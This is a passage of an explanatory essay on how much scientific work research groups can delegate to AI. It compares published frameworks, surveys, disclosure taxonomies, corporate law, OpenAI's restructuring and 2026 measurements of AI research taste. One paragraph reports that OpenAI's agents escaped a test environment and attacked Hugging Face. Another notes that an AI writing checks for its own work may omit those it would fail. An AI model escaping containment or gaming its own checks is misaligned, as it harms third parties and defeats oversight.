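The lists of allowable uses are also less permissive than they look. They cover only uses that leave scientific judgement with the authors, and Branas and Levine say that human control must mean more than approving a process that machines largely direct. "Selecting methods" therefore probably means that an AI may look for a suitable method but may not make the final choice. But the lists don't include this distinction, and a busy reader could easily take them as permission for both.

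The paper's accountability reason is the usual one, that software can't take responsibility for a study's integrity or conclusions. That reason will hold at least as long as the law and professional norms stay the same.

The argument against AI-generated research questions is more fragile because it depends on what AI can't do. Branas and Levine say that machines fundamentally recycle the knowledge in their training data, so machine-generated questions could make science increasingly derivative. This already looks doubtful. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal model. New theorems are hard to describe as recycling, although proving a theorem is not the same as thinking of a good problem.

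Their concern about independence is better. If thousands of laboratories get ideas from a few similar systems, they will have similar mistakes and blind spots, and a better model won't help much if everybody uses it. Heidari and Mohseni cite some evidence for this, in research that links AI use with a narrower range of topics across science. They treat it as a reason for caution about current tools, since later systems might deliberately vary their assumptions. Branas and Levine reply in effect that simulated variety inside one system can't replace real competition between people. Nobody has shown which view is right. The concern about independence is also a capability reason, though it applies to science as a whole rather than to any one researcher.

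### Where does an idea end and a hypothesis begin?

Branas and Levine allow an AI to generate hypotheses but not to generate the initial idea or seed the research question. For example, a group could choose the question "Does this drug shorten hospital stays?" and have an agent write fifty hypotheses that answer it, such as "It shortens stays for patients over 70, because they catch fewer infections."

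Suppose, though, that one of the fifty hypotheses is that patients on the drug go home sooner because the wards that use it have more physiotherapists. This hypothesis about the drug study is also a new research question, and possibly a more useful one than the original. The permission to find gaps in the literature raises the same problem, since identifying a gap is more or less the same as posing a research question.

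Other accounts of research don't separate ideas from hypotheses. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* lists "idea and hypothesis generation" as one of nine tasks in biomedical research. This task includes identifying promising problems, formulating testable hypotheses and assessing feasibility. Branas and Levine would let an AI formulate the hypotheses but not identify the problems or assess feasibility.

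The line is also unclear in the software. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes a Google system in which one component generates hypotheses and research plans and looks for unexplored directions. Some students also draw the line elsewhere. *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Developing Cognitive and Research Talent* reports that postgraduates readily used AI for questionnaire items but hesitated to use it for research problems, objectives or hypotheses.

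A group can still separate questions from hypotheses by the order in which they come. A person writes down the question first, and whatever the agent then suggests in answer counts as a hypothesis. This works until the agent suggests a better question. The group could then adopt it, which seems to break the rule, or ignore it and keep working on the weaker question.

Heidari and Mohseni avoid the difficulty by asking who chooses the question and takes responsibility for it, rather than who thought of it. That rule is better for accountability and easier to apply, because a group can name the person who chose. It does little to stop everyone's questions from becoming alike, but a ban that no journal can enforce wouldn't do much either. Their suggestion that funders deliberately support a wide range of questions is more likely to help.

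### When a person can check the result

Some rules depend on whether someone can check what the AI produced. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, is a physicist's account of what students still need to learn when an agent writes and runs their simulations. It lists five things that "must remain human":

1. Posing the problem, which means deciding what is worth computing.
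2. Choosing the physical model and owning its assumptions.
3. Predicting the result beforehand, without the tool.
4. Specifying the checks that will count as evidence that the result is correct.
5. Taking final responsibility for the claim, since "the AI said so" doesn't justify it.

Engelhardt says that posing the problem, choosing the model and taking final responsibility are part of what it means to do science, so the case for keeping them with people won't weaken as AI improves. This argument is most convincing for final responsibility, which rests on accountability. Posing the problem involves both accountability and legitimacy, because someone has to decide what is worth the effort.

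The reasons for leaving the choice of model to people involve both capability and accountability. The stated reason, that an agent "will implement a wrong model beautifully", is about capability and would no longer apply if agents learned to recognise wrong models. Even then, a person would still need to be accountable for the model's assumptions.

Predicting the result is a safeguard because a student who expects a ball to land after about two seconds will notice if the simulation gives twenty. Having a person write the checks is also a safeguard, because an AI that writes checks for its own work may leave out the ones it would fail. Both reasons rest on the current limits of AI. A separate AI might eventually write good checks, but Engelhardt warns against asking the same model again, because two runs share the same biases.

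People can generally delegate work safely if they can still check the results. Physicists have used library routines for decades without reading the code, but those routines have published algorithms and millions of users who would have noticed a serious fault. A simulation that an agent has just written has only one user, and its graphs will look just as smooth if it is wrong.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tasks in general. When a computer can check the output, as with a formal proof, people can delegate the task without having to trust the AI. For highly subjective tasks, a person usually has to say what they want and keep giving feedback.

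A test that requires only verification can give a different answer from one that requires understanding. Many of OpenAI's October results came with proofs that a computer can check. Someone who needs only a correct theorem, as an engineer might, could delegate the proof completely. Heidari and Mohseni would call the result verified but not yet understood, because a proof checker can confirm an argument that no mathematician can follow. Mathematicians will probably want to understand the proof as well.

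### What people are willing to hand over

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, studied what people would like to delegate. They thought four factors might matter:

- Motivation: whether people enjoy the task, want to master it or think it valuable.
- Difficulty: the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it needs, and people's confidence that a person can do it.
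- Risk: how likely errors are, how much harm they would do, and whether someone must be accountable.
- Trust: whether the AI seems able, seems to share the person's values and can explain itself.

"Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do" reports a survey about 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to reading bedtime stories. It drew about 1,000 responses from Americans on a website for paid online work. Each respondent rated one task and chose among four arrangements, from no AI (1) to full automation (4). The most popular was 2, in which a person leads and the AI assists. On average, respondents did not prefer full automation for any of the tasks.

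Trust was the factor most strongly correlated with willingness to delegate. Belief in the AI's ability had a correlation of 0.52 for tasks that respondents would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would give to an expert. The correlations for shared values were almost as high. Motivation and risk had no statistically significant relationship with willingness to delegate after correction for multiple comparisons.

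Accountability seemed to have little effect on how much AI involvement people preferred, as two medical tasks illustrate. People rated the need for someone to be accountable about the same for diagnosing flu (4.0 out of 5) as for explaining a cancer diagnosis and treatment options to a patient (4.2). But their average preferred level of AI involvement was 2.4 for the flu diagnosis and only 1.4 for the explanation. About five people rated each task, so these averages are rough.

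In these answers, capability counted for much more than accountability, at least in 2019. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) later surveyed 289 American adults about AI agents, using 45 scenarios, in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. People who trusted the agent more again tended to prefer automation, and those who feared that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. In their own words, respondents often said they would let AI do much of a task while a person kept oversight or the final say.

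Surveys like these can't settle what a research group should permit. If the hospital's staff were all happy for an agent to drop the forty patients, the professor would learn that nobody was likely to complain, but not whether the patients had died on the ward.

### A record of what went to AI

*GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)*, by Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues (2025), describes a system for declaring which research tasks an AI did. The taxonomy divides seven areas, from conceptualization to ethical review, into smaller tasks. An author ticks the ones the AI did, and an online tool writes a statement for the paper.

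*Taxonomy of Delegation* (Pinter and Suchikova, 2025) includes a sample disclosure statement in which authors say they delegated code generation, data analysis and translation to ChatGPT "under full human oversight" and take full responsibility for the manuscript. This is more useful than "we used AI to improve clarity", but it doesn't show who had authority over decisions. A group whose statistician approved every exclusion would tick "data analysis", and so would a group that let the agent choose. Both statements would also mention full human oversight, because that phrase is part of the template.

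GAIDeT is based on accountability. It keeps people responsible for whatever the AI did, but it doesn't license any particular use. In the Leiden Madtrics blog post *GAIDeT*, the tool's creators say it is for "clarity, not enforcement" and admit that it can't guarantee verification. The post lists bias analysis among the roles an author might declare. Branas and Levine forbid that use, although they cite GAIDeT among the sources for both their lists. The two positions are compatible because a group can truthfully declare something it shouldn't have done.

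Critics doubt that a record of AI use can stay neutral. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* argues that a standard form treats disclosure as responsibility, and so legitimises using AI for every task it lists. A reply below the post says that GAIDeT only makes AI use visible and doesn't judge whether researchers should use it. The reply is right about what GAIDeT says, but a tick-box beside "drafting conclusions" does make that task look normal to delegate.

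This will matter more if disclosure of AI use becomes universal. The World Conference on Research Integrity (2026) is developing a global standard for reporting AI use in research articles. The second of its three consultation rounds ran from July to October 2026.

### Five decisions under each test

Several entries apply a general rule to a case the source doesn't discuss, because none of these works was designed around the five decisions below. The column for Lubars and Tan shows what their results suggest people would accept, not what anyone should permit.

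| Decision | Heidari and Mohseni | Branas and Levine | Engelhardt | Lubars and Tan | Suchikova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening literature | Yes, in a well-structured field, if authors read what their claims rest on | Yes | Yes, if a person can check the selection | Fairly acceptable: it needs little creativity or social skill | Records it |
| Generating hypotheses | Yes, but a named researcher chooses | Yes, but not the initial idea | AI may suggest; a person poses the problem and predicts the result | Less acceptable: it needs creativity | Records it |
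| Choosing a statistical model | AI may suggest; researchers choose | Yes | No | Depends on trust in the AI's ability | Records it |
| Drafting conclusions | Only after the authors have decided what the results mean | No | Doesn't cover drafting; a person answers for the claim | Depends on trust in the AI's ability | Records it |
| Submitting the paper | AI may send it if the authors can defend it | On neither list; authors answer for the content | Doesn't cover it; a person answers for the claim | Depends on trust in the AI's ability | Names the people responsible |

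Delegating literature screening causes the least disagreement, because people can check a sample of what the agent rejected. The remaining doubt is about training, since Hosseini and colleagues point out that handing tedious jobs such as systematic reviews to agents may harm young researchers' education in unforeseen ways.

The disagreement about hypotheses is partly about what the word means. Engelhardt wants a person to catch errors by predicting the result of a particular calculation. Even if an agent proposed a hundred explanations for the shorter hospital stays, the statistician could still write down, before running any analysis, that the difference should be about a day.

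The tests differ most on whether the choice of a statistical model may be delegated. Branas and Levine want to protect people's role at the beginning and end of a project, where they think human creativity and judgement matter most, and let AI help with nearly everything between. Heidari and Mohseni want to protect researchers' understanding, and researchers who don't understand their model can't tell whether it fits the problem. Engelhardt's rule is about physical models, but the argument also applies to statistical ones. The stricter rule is better here because the choice of model can reverse a conclusion and may involve value judgements.

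When an agent drafts a conclusion, it matters whether the agent decides what to say or only finds the words. If the professor has concluded that the drug doesn't shorten stays and asks an agent to write the paragraph, Heidari and Mohseni would allow it. Branas and Levine might too, since they forbid formulating conclusions but allow editing. If the agent looks at the results and writes "the drug is effective", both would object, even if the professor agrees.

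The tests barely cover submission, probably because until recently only people submitted papers. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* describes a hypothetical scientist who reads and revises an agent's draft, approves it, and tells the agent to send it to a journal. This arrangement passes every test, because the agent only carries out the scientist's decision to submit. If the agent may submit whatever passes its own checks, the scientist has delegated that decision too, and has to answer for a paper that no person decided to publish.

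### The cost of delay

If AI could find a cure years sooner without people understanding the research, insisting that they understand it would lead to deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test is for deciding what science counts as understood, not which treatments doctors may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works. If an AI finds a drug that works in clinical trials, patients can have it while researchers find out why it works. They add that using things nobody understands is also risky, because people are less able to foresee and correct the harm.

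This deals with cures that already exist. It doesn't help if the rules slow down the search, so the paper adds an exception for urgent need. Researchers may suspend or postpone the understanding requirement, for example by leaving investigation and interpretation entirely to AI, on four conditions:

- The stakes are exceptional.
- The institutions and communities affected, or their legitimate representatives, decide on the suspension through a democratic process.
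- The suspension is public.
- The results get priority when researchers later work on understanding them.

The requirement that people direct the research still applies. During an epidemic, an AI could run the search and report that a compound blocks the virus, but people would decide what to search for and whether to use the compound.

The exception answers most of the objection, but two of its conditions are hard to apply. A democratic process takes time, so research funders and patient groups would have to agree before an emergency on who can suspend the rule and for how long. "Exceptional" is also hard to define. Cancer kills enormous numbers of people every year, so it would count as an emergency either always or never.

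How much the rule slows a project depends on how long the rest of the work takes. If a project needs two years of clinical trials, two weeks for people to interpret the results adds about 2%. If an agent can do the whole study overnight, the same two weeks are nearly all of the total time. Heidari and Mohseni admit that no reply removes the cost entirely, because money spent on understanding known results isn't available for finding new ones. Anyone who thinks that science exists only to produce cures will find that cost too high, and won't be persuaded by the argument about understanding for its own sake.

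### Scientists already rely on experts they can't check

No scientist checks everything. The professor in the hospital study may not understand the statistician's model or the chemistry of a blood test, but relies on both. If that is acceptable, why is relying on an AI different?

Philosophers disagree about whether established reliability is enough to justify scientists' use of an AI whose workings nobody can follow. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) starts from the widely held view that modern science needs trust between researchers, not just reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. An opaque AI doesn't meet that condition. In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann replies that scientists can rely on such a system without trusting it if its reliability is established, as they do with AlphaFold2, an AI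 that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge but say it isn't enough for understanding. When a professor relies on a statistician's model, someone in the community understands it, and others can question that person and hold them to account. When everyone relies on an AI result that no person understands, there is nobody to question. They use the same point to explain why older tools did less damage. Most researchers no longer do their calculations by hand, but specialists and toolmakers still know how the software works.

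Ortmann is right about using AlphaFold2's predictions as an instrument, but AlphaFold2's record gives little reason to trust the hospital's agent. Many laboratories have used AlphaFold2 on the same kind of problem, whereas the agent has analysed these records only once. Its analysis is closer to Engelhardt's one-off simulation than to a library routine, so the group has to check it for itself. An agent with a long record on very similar studies would deserve more trust.

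The reply about questioning is weaker than it looks, because people can question an AI too, and it may explain a model more patiently than the statistician does. If its explanation lets people understand and challenge the result, it meets the understanding requirement and the objection no longer applies. Only accountability still separates the AI from the statistician, and Hosseini and colleagues show why naming a person doesn't fully solve the accountability problem. If the results are too complicated for that person to check, the person isn't fully responsible, and the machine can't be responsible at all, so nobody fully answers for the error.

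## Deciding what a research organisation is for

All of these tests start from a project that someone has already decided to run. Before that, someone has to decide what the organisation is for. This decision has five parts, and each of them settles something that looks technical later on. For the hospital and its drug study, they might work like this:

- The mission. If the hospital wants to free beds, length of stay is the right thing to measure, and a patient who dies on the second day has had a short stay. If it wants patients to recover, a death has to count as a failure, so the group needs another measure, such as days spent alive and at home.
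- Whom the work serves. If most of the patients are over 80, the group can't exclude people with dementia just because their records are untidy.
- Which fields to enter or leave. A hospital that has closed its infection research may have nobody who would notice that the drug works by preventing infections.
- What the organisation will refuse to do. If it won't let patients' records leave the building, the agent has to run on the hospital's own computers, perhaps with a weaker model.
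- When to stop. Suppose the group goes on to run a trial and promises to end it as soon as the drug looks harmful. The statistician then has to look at the data several times, and each look needs a stricter test, because repeated looks make a false alarm more likely.

If nobody tells the agent whether the hospital's goal is to free up beds or to make patients healthier, it will pick a measure anyway. The group may then have delegated part of its mission while thinking it was delegating a technical choice. Choosing a particular question, such as which drug to study, comes after deciding on the goal.

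### Should the public or the scientists decide?

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argues that facts alone don't make a question significant, because significance depends on what people care about. *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019) explains Kitcher's ideal of "well-ordered science". Science is well ordered if it pursues the research that an imagined group would choose. The group represents everyone whom research affects, in every country, including people not yet born. Before choosing, its members learn from scientists what each line of research might achieve, listen to one another and adjust their wishes.

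According to *Science’s Social Responsibility*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the ideal in Kitcher's book covers how to divide resources among projects, which moral limits researchers should observe, and how to apply the results. Those three questions are most of what a research organisation has to decide about its purpose.

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave nearly the opposite answer. He compared science to a group of people doing an enormous jigsaw puzzle. If a manager shares out the pieces and the helpers work separately, hardly any pieces fit together. If they work in sight of one another, each can look for the next piece that fits what the others have just done. Polanyi called this mutual adjustment, and thought that a central authority would bring science almost to a standstill.

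Polanyi called the aim of steering science towards public welfare "impossible and indeed nonsensical", because nobody can foresee what a discovery will be good for. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses relativity might have. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

The story also counts against Polanyi, because a government brought the physicists together and told them to build the bomb, rather than leaving them each to choose their own problems. Polanyi allowed for emergencies and deliberately excluded research in industrial and government laboratories from his argument, so it gives a company little guidance.

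Polanyi's other evidence comes from 1945, when a government committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that British universities could fill the gaps. The universities seem to have ignored the lists. At Manchester, where Polanyi was the professor of physical chemistry, nobody showed him the recommendation for a new school of analytical chemistry. Polanyi concluded that no central authority could improve on scientists' own choices, but one set of apparently unread lists is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

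If Kitcher is right, the people whom research affects should have the main say over its aims and limits, and scientists should advise them. If Polanyi is right, scientists should choose for themselves, and funders should support the people and subjects that other scientists rate most highly. Kitcher's view is more convincing for a hospital, whose patients have to live with the results, and Polanyi's for a department of pure mathematics, where a badly chosen problem wastes little except the mathematician's time.

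Polanyi's view gives less reason to exclude AI, because it rests on capability. Polanyi thought the helpers would do best if "the person most competent to do so" decided each step, so an AI that was better at spotting the next piece should presumably be allowed to place it. But if every helper asked the same AI, that would come close to the central authority Polanyi opposed. Kitcher's view looks more like an argument from legitimacy, because it seems to depend on who takes part.

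### An AI that knew our values perfectly

The strongest objection to letting people decide what to research is that an AI that understood everybody's values perfectly might easily choose better, since scientists and funders now choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test under which people still decide the direction of research. They accept that such an AI could exist, and they would welcome its proposals.

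They reply that people work out what they care about partly by deliberating together, so values aren't existing facts that someone could simply discover. They compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

For example, suppose a medical charity has £10 million to spend, and an AI correctly predicts that after a year of discussion its members would put £6 million into malaria and £4 million into tuberculosis. If the charity skips the discussion and follows the prediction, each disease gets the same amount as it would have after the discussion. But the members who wanted more for tuberculosis never had a chance to persuade anyone, so they have less reason to accept the result.

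Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher in support, but Kitcher's ideal supports the objection at least as well as the reply. Larroulet Philippi distinguishes ideals that consist of a procedure, such as democracy, from ideals that consist of an answer, and argues that Kitcher's research agenda is an answer. Kitcher didn't want anyone to hold the imaginary discussion, and thought that imitating it with a whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea". He asked for institutions that produce roughly the right results, and an AI that reliably did so would be such an institution.

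Larroulet Philippi doesn't discuss AI, but the same paper answers the objection in another way, by arguing that nobody can find out what the ideal group would choose. Kitcher thought the group would want research on each disease to match the suffering it causes, leaving aside how easy progress would be. A disease responsible for 5% of the suffering would get about 5% of the effort. But the group might just as reasonably put the worst-off patients first, or spend the same amount on each disease. Comparing health research with cosmology is even harder than comparing diseases.

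If nobody can identify the right answer, nobody can check whether an AI has found it. If two AIs proposed different agendas, people would have to discuss which one to follow. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, goes further and argues that there is no reason to adopt Kitcher's ideal. This criticism doesn't undermine the election analogy, which depends only on the belief that people should govern themselves.

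Heidari and Mohseni admit that human direction can be slow, biased or controlled by narrow interests. They want people to consider a better proposal from an AI, as long as people set the standards for judging it and can still reject it. They would save full deliberation for important decisions because it is so demanding.

King imagines a future in which "virtual research councils" allocate resources while people set social objectives. This division would be hard to maintain, because a council that can move half the money from malaria to dementia can change the objective without any discussion.

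### A laboratory that nobody elected

The election analogy fits a public funder fairly well, since voters choose the government that pays for it, but it fits a private laboratory badly because the public didn't vote for the directors. An AI that chose the laboratory's mission therefore wouldn't bypass any public deliberation. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge part of this difficulty when they say that the scientific community's norms don't bind AI companies the way they bind researchers.

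Part of the analogy still works. A perfect forecast of how the directors will vote isn't a board decision. But this shows only that the directors have the right to decide, not that anyone else should accept what they choose.

Company law is a firmer reason for keeping the decision with people. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the *General Corporation Law* puts the business of every corporation under the direction of a board. Each director must be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than another company or a computer program.

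A casebook on H2O, a library of free legal textbooks, explains that corporate boards can pass almost all their authority to committees of directors, and that the law protects directors who reasonably rely on experts. Boards can also appoint officers and agents, but under the Delaware Code, the board's overall power to direct the company limits the authority it gives them. An opinion from the Delaware Courts quotes the principle that "ultimate responsibility" for managing a corporation "falls on its board of directors".

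A board could therefore ask an AI to compare ten possible missions and recommend one, but the directors would have to adopt it and answer for it. The law doesn't let an AI be a director, however capable it is, and doesn't require the directors to be better than the AI at choosing a mission. This rule makes more sense as a way to keep directors accountable than as a test of capability, because shareholders can remove directors and take them to court. In *Making AI Political*, the AI researcher Togelius (2025) points out that an AI "fears neither death nor taxes and cannot go to jail".

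The rule has limits. A company's certificate of incorporation can give the board's powers to some other person, and a legislature could change the law. The law also can't make directors use their own judgment. If a board approves whatever its AI recommends, the directors still hold the legal authority, but the AI is in effect making the decisions.

Charities are under tighter control because they hold their assets for a stated purpose. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people whom a charity is supposed to benefit.

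### The fight over OpenAI's mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the for-profit business. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would have become a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety.

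The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the charity's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was in principle negotiating for everybody. In October 2025 both states let a revised plan go ahead, on conditions that included these:

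- The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them, and the company has the same mission as the nonprofit.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' profits.
- A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within the company's own risk limits.
- Within a year, the nonprofit's board must have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board.
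- The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change in the company's mission.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets the notice period, which gives the attorney general time to examine a change but no power to veto it. The nonprofit's board also decides for itself whether to give up the special shares that give it control.

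This partly answers the complaint that nobody elected the laboratory, because voters elect both attorneys general. But those voters live in two American states, one with only about a million people, while Kitcher's imaginary group represents everyone. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists safety, the proper use of charitable assets and a promise to stay in California among the state's gains, though the last of these does more for Californians than for humanity.

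Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called its control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A year later *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal, found that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, which they are supposed to be able to overrule. OpenAI had met the condition, though one of the other two directors, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had joined about six weeks before the deadline.

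Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued the company. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. The trial lasted three weeks. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the claims. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

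Both states were soon investigating or suing OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Delaware then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued in November (ABC News, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit as well as the company, and alleges that OpenAI tested, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous.

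The attorneys general could bargain over OpenAI's mission only because there were directors who could accept conditions and a court that could enforce them. An AI might have written a better mission than OpenAI's founders did, and a better plan for keeping to it, but keeping the decision with people made it possible to contest the mission. That didn't guarantee that OpenAI would live up to it.

### Should anyone automate science completely?

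An organisation might also decide that it exists partly so that people can do science. In December 2025, a panel at the AI conference NeurIPS discussed replacing people at every level of the scientific process, and Julian Togelius told the panellists that what they were doing was evil. In the blog post *Please, don't automate science!*, Togelius argues that adding to human knowledge is the most meaningful thing people can do, and that nobody should take it away from them. Togelius, who works on the kind of AI methods used to automate science, opposes "strong" automation, which makes people redundant, but accepts "weak" automation, in which people keep important roles.

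One panellist asked whether Togelius would really put the joy of doing science before a cure for cancer. Togelius answered that people will cure cancer eventually, and that a faster cure isn't worth never being able to do science again. Another panellist suggested that people could do science as a hobby, as they still play chess although computers are better at it. Togelius likes games but finds them less meaningful than discovery. When people said that nobody could stop automation, Togelius replied that society could steer it and should.

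In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) want to build AI scientists, provided that scientific institutions also change. Some of them developed Denario, a system of cooperating agents that searches the literature, writes code and tests hypotheses. In one demonstration, Denario independently identified hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity consistent.

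They borrow the idea of the "adjacent possible", meaning the next steps that existing knowledge puts within reach. They think perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers consist of such steps, and that AI will be superb at them. People would decide which possibilities matter, create new ways of thinking about a field, and take responsibility for its direction. Among other reforms, they suggest requiring a person to authorise on the record any physical experiment an AI starts, any irreversible intervention, and any release of an agent that can modify itself.

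In Togelius's terms, this is weak automation, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Jimenez and colleagues also fear that people will lose their abilities or hand over their judgement without noticing. They disagree with Togelius mainly about whether the technology is inevitable. Jimenez and colleagues say that AI scientists "will be developed" and that what matters is who is in control, while Togelius calls the argument from inevitability cowardly.

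Better AI would also affect the two positions differently. Jimenez and colleagues rely partly on what AI can't do, saying that framing meaningful questions "remains deeply human". That reason would no longer hold if AI learned to reframe a field. People would still be responsible for the direction of science, but they might have little else to do. Togelius's reason gets stronger as AI improves, because people have more to lose.

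Togelius's argument is weakest on cancer patients, who would bear most of the harm from a slower cure while researchers got most of the meaning that comes from doing the research. By Kitcher's standard, patients should have at least as much say in the decision as a hall full of scientists. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology by Catherine Aiken and two colleagues, calls for continuing public discussion of what AI should do in science as well as what it can do. But they want scientists to lead that discussion, as Polanyi probably would have, and the participants they list come from universities, government, philanthropy and industry.

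Even if research were completely automated, someone would still have to decide what it is for. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, propose turning curiosity, interest and surprise into objectives that a machine can compute. Some game-playing programs already have a simple form of curiosity, a reward for taking actions whose results they can't predict well. An AI scientist with such a reward might not need anyone to give it questions. But someone would have chosen the reward, and an AI that investigates whatever is hardest for it to predict might never study malaria.

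A research group can decide how much of its own work to keep for people, though it can't decide on its own whether the world automates science. A university can easily justify keeping some, because teaching people to do research is part of its mission. A charity that raises money for a cure would find it harder to tell its donors that it went more slowly so that its scientists could have meaningful work.

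## Choosing questions and experiments: how good AI judgement now is

Once a charity has decided to work on malaria, someone has to choose which questions to study and which experiments to run. The usual reason for leaving those choices to people is their research taste. This is a capability reason, and researchers have only recently begun to test it, with most of the measurements dating from 2026.

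### Three skills with one name

People use "taste" for at least three skills. The group behind the hospital's drug study needs all of them:

- Choosing the next experiment towards a fixed goal. Suppose the group wants to forecast each patient's stay as accurately as possible. Ten statistical models have all been wrong by about two days, and someone has to pick the eleventh.
- Designing a study that answers its question. Doctors may have given the drug mostly to healthier patients, who would have gone home early anyway. A good designer notices that some wards got the drug in March and others only in June, because of a supply problem, and compares those.
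- Choosing a question worth answering. Perhaps the drug hardly matters and the group should be studying the physiotherapists.

Choosing a question, choosing an experiment and designing a study are skills that don't always go together, and many people design excellent studies of unimportant questions. The skills also differ in how easily they can be tested. A good choice of experiment soon reduces forecast error, which can be measured, and experts can examine a design for flaws. There is no comparable measure of a question's value, which may take decades to become clear.

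### Choosing the next experiment

Anthropic tested its models on sessions from early 2026 in which its own researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where the researcher took an unhelpful direction, showed several Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. It chose the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026.

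These percentages are better evidence that the models improved than that they now choose better than people. Anthropic picked the moments because the person had chosen badly, and says this isn't a like-for-like comparison. A score of 51% means the November model did about as well as a person making a known mistake. The judge was also a Claude model and may be biased towards the kind of step Claude suggests. With only 129 moments, chance could shift either percentage by about eight points.

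Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared models with people directly. They wrote eight problems in AI development and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. In a sample problem that they published but didn't use, the task is to pick the best training text for a small language model from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The model or person being tested only describes experiments and reads the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, writes and runs the code, which keeps programming skill out of the comparison.

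Each contestant could use one H100, a chip for training AI, for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each problem, without AI help in choosing experiments, and the best attempt set the standard. The measure is how much computing time each side needs to reach the same score:

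compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

If the best expert took all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to matching the expert's 40-hour score in about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 is probably ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Results also varied enormously between problems. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

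Models are getting faster at finding good solutions much more quickly than they are getting better at improving those solutions. Since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled about every three months, which would make it 16 times as large after a year. The models' final scores, regardless of time taken, double about every 14.6 months when measured by how far they beat a simple starting solution. That is growth of about 1.8 times a year.

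The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much a result changed when they repeated a run, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated runs. A group could probably reduce this weakness by telling the agent to run everything five times.

This test doesn't show that experts are more inventive than models. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' solutions, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either. Of those, 20% followed standard recipes, 72% combined known methods, and 8% changed part of a known method. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little time for anyone to invent much.

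Models are also getting better at predicting results, a job Engelhardt lists for people. For each of 1,173 experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn gave various models a description and the scores of earlier experiments, then asked them to predict the next score. The best models' accuracy is about halfway between that of guessing that the last score will repeat and the most that random variation allows. When Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early, as a careful scientist would. It seemed to use its computing time better as a result, though the difference could have been chance.

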